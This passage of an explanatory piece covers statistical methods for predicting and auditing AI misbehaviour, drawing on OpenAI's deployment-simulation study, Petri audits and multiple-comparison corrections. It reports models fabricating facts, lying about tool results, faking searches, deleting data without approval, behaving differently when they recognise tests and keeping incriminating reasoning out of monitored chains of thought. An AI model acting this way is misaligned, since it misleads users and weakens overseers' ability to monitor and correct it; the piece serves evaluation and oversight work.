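The study used about 1.3 million conversations from August 2025 to March 2026, with about 200,000 from each of the GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 deployments and about 700,000 from the GPT-5.4 deployment. All the conversations were with the "Thinking" versions of these models and came from users who let OpenAI use their data to improve its models. Williams and colleagues left out temporary chats, business accounts, conversations with attached files and traffic from other companies' software. The study's rates describe only the traffic that remained and may not hold for the rest of ChatGPT's traffic.

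Eleven of the twenty categories concern forbidden content, such as harassment or help with violence. The other nine include fabricating facts, lying about the results of a tool and claiming to be working in the background. All are uncommon, with rates from 2 to 322 per 100,000 replies in GPT-5.4's real traffic.

For GPT-5.4, Williams and colleagues *preregistered* three predictions, which means that they put them on public record before they saw the results:

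- The simulation would forecast rates better than the assumption that every rate stays where it was under GPT-5.2.
- It would also do better than forecasts from "Challenging Prompts", a set of evaluations that OpenAI builds from real prompts on which earlier models misbehaved. These cover nine of the categories. A curve fitted to earlier releases converts their scores into rates.
- No new kind of misaligned behaviour would occur in more than 2.86 of every 100,000 replies.

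The team filed its first forecasts on 6 March 2026, before the release. It then made the simulation more realistic and filed new forecasts on 20 April, after the release but a day before anyone on the team looked at the outcomes.

### How good the forecasts were

The simulation did best at predicting whether a behaviour would become more or less common. Both methods cover nine of the categories, and over three releases the rates in those nine changed by a factor of at least 1.5 on 13 occasions. The simulation predicted the direction correctly in 12 of them (92%), compared with 7 (54%) for the challenging prompts. Across all twenty categories, the simulation was right for 84% of changes of this size.

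Extremism accounts for part of the gap between 92% and 54%. No model gave an unsafe answer to any of the challenging prompts about extremism, so that method predicted "no change" three times and was wrong each time. The simulation was right all three times, but on a difference of about one reply in 200,000. Without extremism, the simulation is right 9 times out of 10 and the challenging-prompt method 7 times out of 10.

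Forecasting the rates themselves was harder. The table shows the number of categories in which the simulation scored better than the method it was compared with, and a p-value for the average score. The p-value is the chance of a result at least this favourable to the simulation if the two methods were equally likely to score better in each category.

| Version of the forecasts | Against GPT-5.2's rates | Against challenging prompts |
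|---|---|---|
| 6 March, before release | 11 of 20, p = 0.64 | 7 of 9, p = 0.13 |
| 20 April, results unseen | 12 of 20, p = 0.20 | 8 of 9, p = 0.006 |
| Corrected after seeing results | 11 of 20, p = 0.66 | 6 of 9, p = 0.047 |

Both corrections weakened the case for the simulation. A programming error had made the challenging prompts look worse than they were, and someone had typed 74 instead of 267.7 as GPT-5.2's rate of fabricated facts. Williams and colleagues report the corrected figures as their result, but they do not treat p = 0.047 as confirmation because they made the changes after seeing the outcomes. The simulation probably does forecast rates better than challenging prompts, but there is no evidence that it forecasts them better than simply assuming they will stay the same.

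The scoring rule gives the most weight to common behaviours, so a few of them dominate the comparison with GPT-5.2's rates. Lying about tools rose from 65 to 207 per 100,000, close to the simulation's forecast of 198. The simulation also forecast that fabricated facts would fall from 268 to 127, but they rose to 322. The effects of these two forecasts on the comparison nearly cancelled out. The largest proportional error was for *calculator hacking*, in which the model uses its browser as a calculator while behaving as though it had run a search. The simulation forecast a rate of 1.7 per 100,000, and the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times the forecast.

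The simulation predicted the new rate better than the old rate did in 8 of the 11 categories where the rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, but in only 3 of the 9 where it changed less. The old rate is hard to beat when little changes, and a company most needs to foresee large changes. But nobody knows before a release which rates will change a lot, so the simulation's better record on large changes doesn't help a company decide which forecasts to trust.

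Across 60 forecasts for three releases, the correlation between forecast and real rates was 0.91 on a logarithmic scale. A high correlation is easy to achieve here, because the behaviours differ so much in frequency that almost any sensible forecast would rank them well. For GPT-5.4 alone, the published rates give a correlation of about 0.88 for the simulation and 0.87 for a forecast that reuses GPT-5.2's rates. The typical error is more informative. *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), OpenAI's summary of the work, reports a median error of a factor of 1.5 and worst errors of roughly ten times that.

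### A limit on behaviours nobody has listed

The prediction about new kinds of misbehaviour uses the union bound directly. Williams and colleagues assumed that their audit would catch any new behaviour that appeared at least ten times among the 700,000 real replies, and that there would be at most ten new behaviours. They wanted at most a 5% chance of missing any that was common enough to matter, which allows a 0.5% chance of missing each one when divided equally among the ten.

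The threshold is 2.86 per 100,000 because a behaviour with that rate would appear about 20 times on average in 700,000 replies, and would have only a 0.5% chance of appearing fewer than ten times. Allowing for ten behaviours raises the threshold only a little, since it would be about 2.2 per 100,000 for a single new behaviour. For a thousand, it would be about 3.9.

The audit of GPT-5.4's real traffic found nothing new, as predicted. The strength of this result depends almost entirely on the assumption that the audit notices anything that occurs ten times in 700,000 replies. The only evidence for that assumption is that the audit found calculator hacking, which first appeared with GPT-5.1, when Williams and colleagues ran it on a simulation of that model's deployment. But calculator hacking was the most frequent misaligned behaviour in any of these deployments, so finding it is weak evidence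 that the audit would notice something that occurs ten times.

### How much of the error was chance

With about 200,000 prefixes and twenty questions, the Hoeffding formula gives a simultaneous margin of about 0.41 percentage points, or 410 per 100,000. Every behaviour on the list is rarer than that. As with the rule of three, intervals based on the number of cases found are much narrower here.

The next table gives such intervals for four of the GPT-5.4 forecasts, assuming 200,000 independent prefixes. The narrower interval applies if only that one category is of interest. The wider one uses the union bound to cover all twenty categories at once. All figures are per 100,000 replies.

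| Behaviour | Forecast | 95% interval, one question | 95% interval, twenty questions | Real rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fabricated facts | 127.2 | 112 to 143 | 103 to 151 | 322.3 |
| Lying about tools | 198.2 | 179 to 218 | 168 to 228 | 206.8 |
| Calculator hacking | 1.7 | 0.3 to 4.4 | 0.1 to 6.4 | 35.2 |
| Extremism | 1.3 | 0.1 to 3.6 | 0.0 to 5.5 | 4.6 |

Fabricating facts is relatively common in this study. The forecast missed by 195, and chance accounts for at most 24 of that, even with the allowance for twenty questions. For calculator hacking, which seemed rare in the simulation, the allowance raises the upper limit from 4.4 to 6.4, still far below 35.2. A separate sample for each category would have required four million replies instead of 200,000 and would not have corrected either miss.

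For extremism, by contrast, chance could explain the whole error, because the forecast rests on about two replies. The real rate lies outside the interval for one question but inside the wider interval for twenty questions at once. Only a larger sample would improve this forecast.

The same arithmetic works for all twenty categories if it also allows for chance in the real rates. About seven forecasts missed by more than chance can explain. The count would have been nine if each category had been the only one estimated. Estimating twenty categories from one sample made the intervals about 50% wider, but most of the error in these forecasts came from differences between the simulation and the real deployment.

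### An imperfect copy of the real conditions

A simulation can go wrong because the new model works under different conditions from those it meets after release, or because users have started asking for different things. To separate the two, Williams and colleagues ran the simulation of GPT-5.4 again after its release, this time with prefixes from its own deployment. The error of a forecast then splits into two factors:

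$$\frac{\text{forecast}}{\text{real rate}} = \frac{\text{forecast}}{\text{rerun}} \times \frac{\text{rerun}}{\text{real rate}}$$

The forecast and the rerun use the same model and software but different prompts, so the ratio between them measures the effect of the changed prompts. The rerun and the real rate come from the same model with prompts from the same period, so any large difference between them must come from the simulated conditions. These two effects can have opposite signs and partly cancel.

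Most of the largest errors, including the one for calculator hacking, came from differences between the simulated and real environments. With a perfect copy of the real environment, the largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5 instead of 21. Williams and colleagues suspect that the main cause was the software they used to run the model, which differed from the software that serves ChatGPT users. They have since fixed this.

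Changed prompts caused the smaller share of the worst errors, which is encouraging because better engineering can improve the conditions, but nobody can sample next month's prompts. However, each new model in this series was much like the last, and people used it in similar ways. If a release lets users do something they could not do before, old conversations will contain no examples of it. Williams and colleagues caution against reading their results as evidence about such a release.

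Prompts and conditions also change while a model is in service. For the typical category, the rate varied more from week to week within one deployment than from one model to the next, although OpenAI was also changing the models' standing instructions during those weeks. Williams and colleagues had drawn their prefixes from the whole of each earlier deployment, and concluded that using only the most recent weeks might have been better. That sample would be smaller and so have more sampling error, but its prompts would be closer to the ones the new model will receive.

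### When the grader is wrong

The comparison with real traffic cannot reveal an error in the graders, because the same graders produced both numbers. Let $p$ be the true rate of a behaviour, $s$ the share of real cases that the grader catches and $f$ the share of harmless replies that it flags by mistake. The rate it reports is then

$$ps + (1-p)f$$

Suppose a behaviour occurs in 10 of every 100,000 replies, and the grader catches all ten but also flags 0.1% of the 99,990 harmless replies. That adds about 100 false alarms, so the estimated rate is about 110 per 100,000, eleven times the true rate. About ten in every eleven flags are wrong, even though the grader is right 99.9% of the time, which would be excellent for most purposes.

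A perfect simulation would forecast a reported rate of 110, and real traffic would show 110, so the forecast would look accurate. If the next model showed the behaviour twice as often, the reported rate would rise from 110 to 120. Two samples of 200,000 could not reliably distinguish that 9% rise from chance. Larger samples would eventually show that the reported rate had risen, but not that the behaviour had become twice as common.

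A grader's false alarms are included in its published rate, so they cannot exceed that rate. In GPT-5.4's real traffic, 15 of the 20 categories had rates below 100 per 100,000, so their graders must each have wrongly flagged fewer than 0.1% of replies. For extremism, with a rate of 4.6 per 100,000, the limit is about one reply in 22,000. The published rates do not limit how many cases a grader could have missed.

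Because one model graded every category, its errors may also affect many categories at once. For example, if GPT-5 Thinking tends to grade responses as honest because they sound confident, it could undercount cases of fabricated facts, concealed uncertainty and false claims of finished work.

Williams and colleagues used graders that OpenAI had already validated for its published safety reports. They point out that catching deception often requires a chain of thought that reveals what the model intended. Validation on today's models cannot rule out that later models will reason less openly, in which case the measured rate of deception could fall even if the models deceive just as often.

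### Models that recognise a test

A model may behave better when it can tell that it is being tested. A random sample of test prompts would then accurately estimate its average behaviour in tests, but not in real use. Schoen and Nitishinskaya (2026) report in *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* that current models' awareness of being evaluated has influenced their results on alignment tests.

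Real conversations should give a model fewer clues than invented ones that it is being tested. To check, Williams and colleagues compared GPT-5.2's real traffic, a simulation of that traffic and a collection of conventional tests. Some of the tests measure *alignment*, such as whether a model will scheme or cheat, and others measure skill in programming or mathematics. The team had a separate copy of GPT-5.2 judge whether each conversation came from an evaluation. They also searched the model's chain of thought for statements that it was being tested for alignment, and separately for *metagaming*, which is reasoning about how someone will grade or monitor the model.

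| Measure | Real traffic | Simulation | Alignment tests | Skill tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judged to be an evaluation | 5.4% | 5.1% | about 100% | 98.9–100% |
| Mentions an alignment test | 0.018% | 0.007% | 1.2–26.8% | 0% |
| Metagaming | 0.12% | 0.076% | 62–76% | 0.8–29% |

By all three measures, the simulation looks like real use, unlike the conventional tests. The judge could identify those tests from obvious signs alone, such as exam-style questions or a request for a file called "solution.py". When it mistook real traffic for a test, the user was often trying out the model's abilities or asking for help with schoolwork.

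The 26.8% comes almost entirely from one test about sabotaging safety evaluations. That test supplied about 6,000 of the 10,000 samples in its group, and the model mentioned being tested in 44% of those 6,000. It never mentioned being tested in 8 of the group's other 14 tests. Conventional tests clearly differ a good deal in how recognisable they are as tests, at least judging by what the model writes.

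Awareness was slightly lower in the simulation than in real traffic. A commenter on the forum post *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* suggested that the rates differ because models become suspicious when a tool fails or a file changes unexpectedly. If so, the lower rate is a minor sign that the simulation had too few of these events.

In this comparison, GPT-5.2 continued conversations that it had begun itself. In a real forecast, a new model continues a conversation in which an older model wrote all the earlier replies. The new model might notice the change of style and become suspicious, and this comparison didn't test for that.

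### Coding agents

Simulating a chat mostly requires a prefix and a model, but a coding agent also runs commands, edits files and calls other services, often hundreds of times for one task. Giving an unreleased model access to the real systems could cause the damage the evaluator is trying to predict, so Williams and colleagues had another language model generate the tools' responses.

They tested this on about 120,000 tasks that OpenAI staff had given to Codex, the company's coding agent. A judge model saw the real and simulated versions of each task side by side and had to pick the real one. At first it picked the simulated version 11.6% of the time. The team then gave the tool simulator the original record of the task, a copy of the code as it stood at the time, a searchable collection of past tool responses and read-only access to network services. With all of these, the judge picked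 the simulated version 49.5% of the time, about the rate expected from guessing.

OpenAI has since used the method on a much stronger model, GPT-6 Astra, released in September. The model's safety report, *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), describes a simulation of 54,218 internal Codex tasks. For each task, Astra and its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, continued the same prefix. A monitor flagged serious misbehaviour, such as deleting data without approval, in 34 of Astra's runs and 73 of Sol's, a drop of 53%. With counts this small, the true drop could plausibly be anywhere from about 30% to 70%, so Astra's lower flag rate is unlikely to be due to chance.

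The finding that Astra misbehaves half as often is less certain. Its chain of thought showed awareness of being evaluated in 9.6% of runs, compared with 2.8% for Sol and 0.76% in the original traffic, which came from a mixture of models. The simulation did not match reality as closely here as it did for GPT-5.2 in chat. To check whether awareness explained the result, OpenAI left out tasks in which either model mentioned being evaluated, and Astra still had about 57% fewer serious flags. This check misses any awareness that a model doesn't put into words. In OpenAI's side-by-side test, which it considers more informative, the judge mistook Astra's simulated run for the real one 42.6% of the time, somewhat below 50%.

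Some of the drop in flags could also come from the monitor missing more of Astra's misbehaviour. It judged these runs by their chain of thought, and the same system card reports that Astra is less likely than Sol to put incriminating information there.

### Public conversations as a substitute

Only OpenAI can draw a random sample of its own traffic, so outside evaluators need another source of realistic prompts. The obvious candidate is WildChat, a public collection of a million conversations from 2023 and 2024. Its users got free access to ChatGPT in return for agreeing to let their conversations be published. They used much older models, and the topics they were willing to share may not be typical.

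Williams and colleagues had GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 each write the last reply in 100,000 WildChat conversations, then compared how often each behaviour appeared with its real rate. The mean error was a factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 when they used recent OpenAI traffic. When they used WildChat to predict which of two models would misbehave more, they were right 63.9% of the time, slightly better than the 50% expected by chance. With 100,000 conversations, chance errors are small for the common behaviours, so the extra error for these comes mostly from using WildChat instead of recent OpenAI traffic.

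Outsiders usually can't read a model's chain of thought, either. Hiding it from the graders raised the mean error for dishonesty and related categories from a factor of 2.5 to 3.1, a difference that could be due to chance.

Sheahan and Carroll (2026), in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, extended the test to five models and 19 categories. Their estimates had a correlation of 0.65 with the real rates, and 95% were within a factor of about 11. WildChat conversations elicited calculator hacking in GPT-5.1 at a rate similar to the real one, although they are older than the behaviour. Outdated prompts can evidently still reveal a new fault, provided that the fault shows up in ordinary requests.

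The estimates were much worse for the six categories most closely tied to work with tools, such as lying about a tool's results, with errors about 37 times as large as in the other categories. About two-thirds of the sampled conversations had at most two user messages, and 3% contained only a greeting. Such conversations give a model few chances to misreport a long task.

Researchers can also use public prompts to compare models from different companies. Sheahan and Carroll sent 10,000 WildChat prompts to 15 models from four companies and had GPT-5.4 Thinking decide whether each reply contained anything misaligned. GPT-5.4 Thinking may be lenient when judging other OpenAI models. Using another OpenAI model as the judge hardly changed the ranking, but that model could have the same bias.

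The ranking included 11 models that had also been ranked by Petri, Anthropic's tool for automated audits, and the two rankings agreed on which model was higher in 53 of 55 pairs. This is surprising, because Petri uses invented scenarios designed to provoke serious misbehaviour, whereas WildChat is full of everyday requests. Sheahan and Carroll offer two explanations and do not choose between them. A model's behaviour in everyday conversations may help predict its behaviour when the stakes are high, or Petri's overall score may largely reflect ordinary faults such as made-up facts and badly judged refusals.

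## An automated audit scored on dozens of behaviours

Petri, the audit tool whose ranking of models closely matched the WildChat ranking, gives each conversation dozens of scores. Comparing several models on every score quickly adds up to thousands of comparisons. With that many, some differences will look real by chance, and statisticians have long disagreed about how strictly to guard against this.

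### How an audit produces its scores

Anthropic released Petri in October 2025 with a pilot comparison of 14 models. An audit starts from a *seed*, a short instruction that describes a situation to explore, such as a user in a manic episode who wants encouragement. According to Meridian Labs' *Inspect Petri*, the tool's current documentation, each audit uses three language models. The target is the model under test. The auditor invents the user, writes the target's standing instructions and holds a conversation of up to 30 turns, simulating any tools the target calls. The auditor can also return to an earlier point and try another approach. The judge reads the transcript and scores it from 1 to 10 on each dimension, such as sycophancy or awareness of being tested, citing messages as evidence.

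The pilot used 111 seeds and, according to *Petri*, an unofficial summary of the release, 36 dimensions. The current version has more than 170 seeds and 38 dimensions. Anthropic has used Petri in its alignment assessment of every Claude model since Claude Sonnet 4.5. It has handed Petri's development to Meridian Labs, a nonprofit, so that people outside the company will see the results as neutral.

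### Counting the comparisons

Fourteen models scored on 36 dimensions give 504 averages. The models form 91 pairs, and each pair can be compared on every dimension, so there are 3,276 possible comparisons. If all 14 models behaved identically, about 164 of those comparisons would still have a p-value below 0.05.

Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) reports a larger audit. Two auditors each tested every target model on 181 seeds, and three judges from different companies scored the resulting 362 transcripts per model, giving 1,086 sets of scores for each. Every average has a 95% interval, but Anthropic does not mention correcting for the number of comparisons. Each interval therefore applies to only one score of one model, and is too narrow for a reader searching all the charts for the most worrying difference.

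Anthropic also runs a bigger internal audit for its system cards, the safety reports that accompany its models. *Automated Behavioral Audit*, an outside summary of the April 2026 card for Claude Mythos Preview, describes about 30 dimensions and 2,300 sessions per model, based on roughly 1,150 handwritten scenarios. Comparing a new model with three earlier ones on 30 dimensions takes 90 comparisons, and four or five would be significant at the 5% level by chance.

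The newest card, for Claude Mythos 5.2, includes one difference that is hard to attribute to chance. In one audit, an investigator with access to the model's internal activity looks for signs that the model treats the situation as a test and lets this affect a choice. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports such signs in 43% of transcripts for Mythos 5.2, against 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5. If these shares are based on as many sessions as the April audit, the gap between 43% and 36% is about 4.9 standard errors, or 3.4 if the two sessions from each scenario always gave the same result. The gap between 36% and 35% is well under one standard error in both cases.

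Most readers of a system card see only a verbal summary of such results. In the executive summary of Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, the paragraph on harmlessness makes eight specific comparisons with Opus 5. It describes election integrity as slightly lower "but within the margin of error" and mentions five other differences without a margin, including worse results on surveillance and influence operations. If nothing had changed between the two models, there would still be about a one-in-three chance that at least one of eight independent comparisons would fall outside its 95% margin.

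The chance rises quickly with the length of the list. Suppose an evaluator compares a new model with its predecessor on 100 behaviours, none of which has changed. At the 5% level she should expect five false alarms. If the errors are independent, the chance of at least one is

$$1 - 0.95^{100} = 99.4\%$$

### What an interval means when people wrote the seeds

People wrote the seeds, but all these calculations treat them as a random sample. Anthropic calls the share of seeds that could bring out any given behaviour "largely arbitrary" and advises reading the scores as relative. Suppose 18 of 181 seeds give a model an opportunity to deceive someone, and it does so in half of them, or 5% of all conversations. If Anthropic adds 18 more seeds of the same kind, the figure rises to 9% even though the model hasn't changed.

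The intervals can still support narrower claims, either about these particular seeds or about all the seeds that the same people might have written in the same way. This is like the distinction between NIST's two kinds of accuracy. The larger set of seeds is imaginary, but it is useful for comparing models. Neither kind of interval estimates how often the model deceives its users.

Each seed has six sets of scores, one for each combination of two auditors and three judges. An interval for the wider set must be computed with these six as one group, like repeated answers to one prompt. If the six always agreed, counting them as independent would make the interval too narrow by a factor of about 2.4.

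Seed selection can also bias a comparison between models. Anthropic advises trying drafts of new seeds on a few models, in some cases including older ones such as Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which misbehave more readily. This is a sensible way to test whether a seed works, but a seed that makes an old model misbehave is more likely to be kept than one that would make only a new model misbehave. Part of the apparent improvement from old models to new ones could therefore come from this selection, which no interval accounts for.

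### Bonferroni, Holm and Benjamini–Hochberg

Suppose the evaluator compares two models on five behaviours and sorts the p-values from smallest to largest. Each of the three standard corrections sets a threshold for every p-value.

| Behaviour | p-value | Bonferroni | Holm | Benjamini–Hochberg |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 0.004 | 0.010 | 0.010 | 0.010 |
| Flattery | 0.012 | 0.010 | 0.0125 | 0.020 |
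| Fabricated facts | 0.021 | 0.010 | 0.0167 | 0.030 |
| Needless refusal | 0.045 | 0.010 | 0.025 | 0.040 |
| Harassment | 0.300 | 0.010 | 0.050 | 0.050 |

Without correction she would report four changes, because four p-values are below 0.05.

*Bonferroni* applies the union bound and divides 0.05 by the number of tests, so only lying about tools passes.

*Holm* goes through the p-values from smallest to largest and compares each with 0.05 divided by the number of tests not yet passed, which is five, then four, then three. It stops at the first failure, and all remaining tests fail too. Here, lying about tools and flattery pass, but fabricated facts fails, so everything after it also fails. Holm gives the same protection against false alarms as Bonferroni and never finds fewer changes. If three of the five behaviours have not changed, only those three can cause a false alarm. At most two other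 tests can pass before the first false alarm, so its threshold is at most 0.05/3. By the union bound, the chance that any of the three p-values is below 0.05/3 is at most 5%.

*Benjamini–Hochberg* sets a threshold for each p-value by multiplying 0.05 by the p-value's rank, counting from the smallest, and dividing by the number of tests. It accepts the largest p-value that is below its own threshold, along with every smaller one. Here that is the p-value for fabricated facts, which ranks third, so she reports three changes.

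Bonferroni and Holm limit the family-wise error rate, the chance of even one false alarm. Benjamini–Hochberg limits the *false discovery rate*, the expected share of false alarms among the reported changes. If an evaluator reports twenty changes and can accept that one of them is probably false, the false discovery rate is the more natural rate to limit. But it is an average over many audits, so the share of false alarms in any one report may be much higher.

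Bonferroni and Holm are valid however the errors are related. The usual proof for Benjamini–Hochberg assumes that the errors are independent or have a particular kind of positive dependence. A version that is valid however they are related divides the thresholds by $1 + 1/2 + \dots + 1/M$, which is about 5.2 for 100 tests, so it loses much of the method's advantage.

### Errors that move together

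Behaviours measured on the same responses do not err independently. If a sample happens to contain unusually many medical questions, the measured rates of invented dosages, missing warnings and misplaced confidence may all be too high. For two behaviours with true rates $p_1$ and $p_2$ that occur together in a share $p_{12}$ of responses, the correlation between the errors of their estimates is

$$\frac{p_{12} - p_1p_2}{\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)\,p_2(1-p_2)}}$$

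If each occurs in 10% of responses and both occur in 8%, the correlation is 0.78.

Correlation makes false alarms occur together, so that many audits have none and a few have twenty, although the expected number is still five in 100. A dozen behaviours that all seem to have become worse may therefore be much weaker evidence than a dozen separate findings.

The next table is for 100 behaviours, with the same correlation between every pair of errors. The last two columns give the threshold that keeps the chance of any false alarm at 5%, and the chance of detecting a true change of 2.8 standard errors at that threshold.

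| Correlation | Chance of a false alarm without correction | Threshold, in standard errors | Chance of detecting the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 99.4% | 3.5 | 25% |
| 0.5 | 78% | 3.3 | 31% |
| 0.9 | 22% | 2.7 | 55% |

Bonferroni uses 3.5 whatever the correlation is. In a real audit every pair of behaviours has a different correlation, but the evaluator can find the right threshold from her own data with a *bootstrap* of the largest deviation:

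1. Draw as many prompts as the sample contains, at random and with replacement, keeping all the labels for each prompt together.
2. Recalculate the estimate for every behaviour, and divide its distance from the original estimate by its standard error.
3. Record the largest of these values, ignoring the sign.
4. Repeat a few thousand times, and use the value that only 5% of the repetitions exceed as the threshold.

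Keeping the labels together preserves their correlations in every repetition, so the evaluator doesn't have to estimate them separately. For Petri, the evaluator would draw seeds rather than transcripts and keep all six sets of scores with each seed. The method works badly for rare behaviours, because a behaviour missing from the original sample will also be missing from every redrawn sample, and the bootstrap would estimate its error as zero.

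It also misses errors that would be the same in every sample. Anthropic found an example when it made Petri's scenarios more realistic by rewriting seeds and having a classifier send implausible messages back to the auditor. Together, these changes cut signs of test awareness in Claude models by a median of 47%. Several models also showed less unprompted drastic action, apparently because the opportunities for it now came later and were easier to miss. Making the scenarios more realistic thus shifted scores on two dimensions, which redrawing the old seeds would not have revealed.

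### Comparing two models on the same prompts

Correlated errors help when an evaluator wants to measure the difference between two models. If both models answer the same prompts, an unusually provocative sample makes both look worse, and much of that error cancels when one score is subtracted from the other.

Take 2,000 prompts on which the old model flatters the user 10% of the time and the new one 8%. With a separate sample of 2,000 for each model, the difference of two points would have a standard error of 0.90. Now suppose that both models saw the same prompts and that both flattered on 7% of them. The old model alone did so on 3%, or 60 prompts, and the new one alone on 1%, or 20 prompts. The standard error is then

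$$\sqrt{\frac{0.03 + 0.01 - (0.03 - 0.01)^2}{2000}} = 0.44 \text{ points}$$

Pairing the models on the same prompts raises the difference from 2.2 standard errors to 4.5. Separate samples would need about four times as many prompts to reach the same precision. Pairing doesn't improve precision if the models misbehave on unrelated prompts, but successive models from one company often misbehave on the same prompts.

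McNemar's test uses the same idea. It excludes the 1,920 prompts on which the models agreed and computes the probability of a split at least as uneven as 60 to 20 if each of the other 80 prompts were equally likely to go either way.

In *Speculative Decoding at Temperature Zero*, Kadadekar (2026) used McNemar's test to check whether speculative decoding makes a language model less safe. This method speeds up the main model by having a smaller model draft text for it to check. For each of three pairs of models, Kadadekar ran 953 prompts with and without the draft model. The labels differed on only two to four prompts per pair, with p-values of 1.0, 0.5 and 0.625. With two differing prompts, the smallest possible p-value is 0.5, so a non-significant result is weak evidence on its own that the method leaves safety unchanged.

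Kadadekar therefore also tested for equivalence, which means showing that any difference is smaller than a stated margin, here three percentage points. Of 27 comparisons, 25 passed. The other two were knowledge tests in which the measured difference was exactly zero and the formula for the interval did not work. Kadadekar applied a Holm correction to another 11 comparisons, starting from a threshold of 0.0045, and stated this correction more clearly than most safety evaluations do.

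Petri tests every target with the same seeds, so its results can also be paired, although the conversations diverge as the auditor reacts to each target. The published intervals describe each model separately. Two models can differ significantly even when their intervals overlap, though readers often assume otherwise. For two independent estimates with equal standard errors, the intervals stop overlapping at a difference of 3.9 standard errors, but a difference of 2.8 is already significant. With paired results, an even smaller difference may be significant.

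### The case against correction

The epidemiologist Kenneth Rothman argued in *No Adjustments Are Needed for Multiple Comparisons* (1990) that researchers should not correct for multiple comparisons at all. A correction reduces false alarms but causes researchers to miss more real effects. Rothman thought this trade-off makes sense only if chance is the default explanation for everything, and that scientists who study the natural world have no reason to assume it is. He thought they should be willing to follow leads that may turn out to be wrong.

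Correcting for 100 behaviours makes real changes much harder to detect. Without correction, a true change of 2.8 standard errors has an 80% chance of being significant at the 5% level. The Bonferroni correction lowers the level to 0.05%, which reduces that chance to 25%.

Whether to correct depends on how much harm each kind of mistake does. Suppose three of the 100 behaviours have become worse by 2.8 standard errors. Without correction, the evaluator can expect about 4.9 false alarms and 0.6 missed changes. With Bonferroni, she can expect almost no false alarms but 2.3 missed changes. Not correcting is better if a missed change is worse than about three false alarms, or about nine if only one behaviour has become worse. A false alarm in an audit usually means that somebody spends a few days reading transcripts, while a missed change may mean that millions of people use a model that deceives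 them more often. If the harms are that unequal, Rothman is right that most safety audits should not correct.

Correction also depends on which tests count as one family, and a developer can influence that. A p-value of 0.001 for deception passes the Bonferroni threshold of 0.00125 for a list of 40 behaviours. If the developer adds 60 harmless questions about tone and formatting, the threshold falls to 0.0005, and the same evidence of deception no longer counts as significant. Behaviours that could stop a release therefore belong on a separate short list, settled before anyone sees the results, as OpenAI's preregistered predictions were.

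An evaluator who has to show that a model is safe may not need to correct for the number of tests. Suppose a model passes only if tests show that none of the 100 behaviours has risen by more than a set margin. If one of them has risen by more, the model can pass only if the test for that behaviour is wrong, which has a probability of at most 5%. But more tests make it harder for the developer to get an unchanged model passed. If each unchanged behaviour had a 95% chance of passing its test, independently of the others, an unchanged model would pass all 100 only 0.6% of the time. The developer would need a larger sample to make each test more reliable.

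Some findings do not need a statistical test. If a transcript shows a model inventing a document to mislead its user, the model is capable of doing that, however many other transcripts the evaluator searched. Petri's judges pick out the most concerning transcripts for people to read, and correcting for multiple comparisons there would only hide cases. The correction matters when someone claims that a behaviour has become more common.

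### Pulling estimates together

*Why We (Usually) Don't Have to Worry About Multiple Comparisons* (Gelman, Hill and Yajima, 2012) proposes changing the estimates instead of the thresholds. It uses a *hierarchical model*, which assumes that the true changes in all the behaviours come from a common distribution and estimates the spread of that distribution from the data. The model then moves each measured change towards the average, and moves it further if the measurements are noisy or the true changes seem similar.

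If the true changes have mean zero and standard deviation $\tau$, and each measurement has standard error $s$, the new estimate is

$$\text{measured change} \times \frac{\tau^2}{\tau^2 + s^2}$$

With $s$ equal to one percentage point, three values of $\tau$ give quite different results.

| Spread of true changes, $\tau$ | A measured change of 3 points becomes | Measured change needed for a 95% interval without zero |
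|---|---|---|
| 0.5 points | 0.6 points | 4.4 points |
| 1 point | 1.5 points | 2.8 points |
| 3 points | 2.7 points | 2.1 points |

The method is stricter than Bonferroni when the measured changes vary little more than they would by chance, and hardly corrects at all when they vary a lot, whereas Bonferroni's correction depends only on the number of tests. Bonferroni also doesn't adjust the estimates, and those that pass a strict threshold tend to be exaggerated. For example, a true change of 2.8 standard errors that passes the threshold for 100 tests will have an average measured value of about 4.1 standard errors.

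For safety, the weak point is the common distribution, which treats deception, harassment and needless refusal as interchangeable before the data come in. If 39 behaviours barely move and the fortieth jumps by four points, a model with $\tau = 0.5$ would shrink the jump to 0.8 points, though an isolated jump is what an audit most needs to catch. Statisticians can allow for occasional large changes or group similar behaviours together, but forty behaviours provide little data to show which version is right. Shared errors also cause trouble, because if the seeds make every behaviour look two points worse, the simple formula treats this as forty separate pieces of evidence.

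### Screening first and confirming later

An evaluator can follow up every lead, as Rothman wanted, and still limit false positives in her final report. She screens all 100 behaviours at the 5% level without correction, then retests only the flagged ones on a fresh sample. If three of the 100 behaviours really changed, she can expect about seven flags, so in the second stage she has to correct for only about seven tests.

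The table compares her options. It assumes that each real change is 2.8 times the standard error she would get with 10,000 prompts, and that grading each behaviour takes one label per response.

| Design | Prompts | Labels per model | Chance of reporting each real change |
|---|---|---|---|
| One sample, no correction | 10,000 | 1 million | 80%, with about five false alarms |
| One sample, Bonferroni | 10,000 | 1 million | 25% |
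| Larger sample, Bonferroni | 24,000 | 2.4 million | 80% |
| Screen, then confirm on 20,000 | 30,000 | 1.14 million | 72% |

Screening cuts the grading by more than half here, but it doesn't reduce the number of prompts she needs. Every prompt in the larger sample is used for all 100 behaviours, so she detects more with 24,000 prompts and a Bonferroni correction than with 30,000 prompts in two stages. The reduction in grading matters when people have to check the labels, or when a judge has to read a long transcript separately for each behaviour. She can also use the fresh sample to estimate each change without the exaggeration caused by selection, and to fairly test suspicions that came from reading the first responses.

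Current tools already suit this division of labour. Meridian Labs recommends Petri for exploring a range of behaviours and a companion tool, Bloom, for measuring a single behaviour reproducibly. Bloom generates scenarios for a behaviour the researcher specifies. These scenarios come from a different distribution than Petri's, so they are not strictly a fresh sample. If a new model scores as more deceptive than its predecessor in both Petri and Bloom, the conclusion is stronger because it holds across different scenarios. If the difference appears only in Petri, it may be due to chance, or it may occur only in situations like Petri's.

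### What evaluators report

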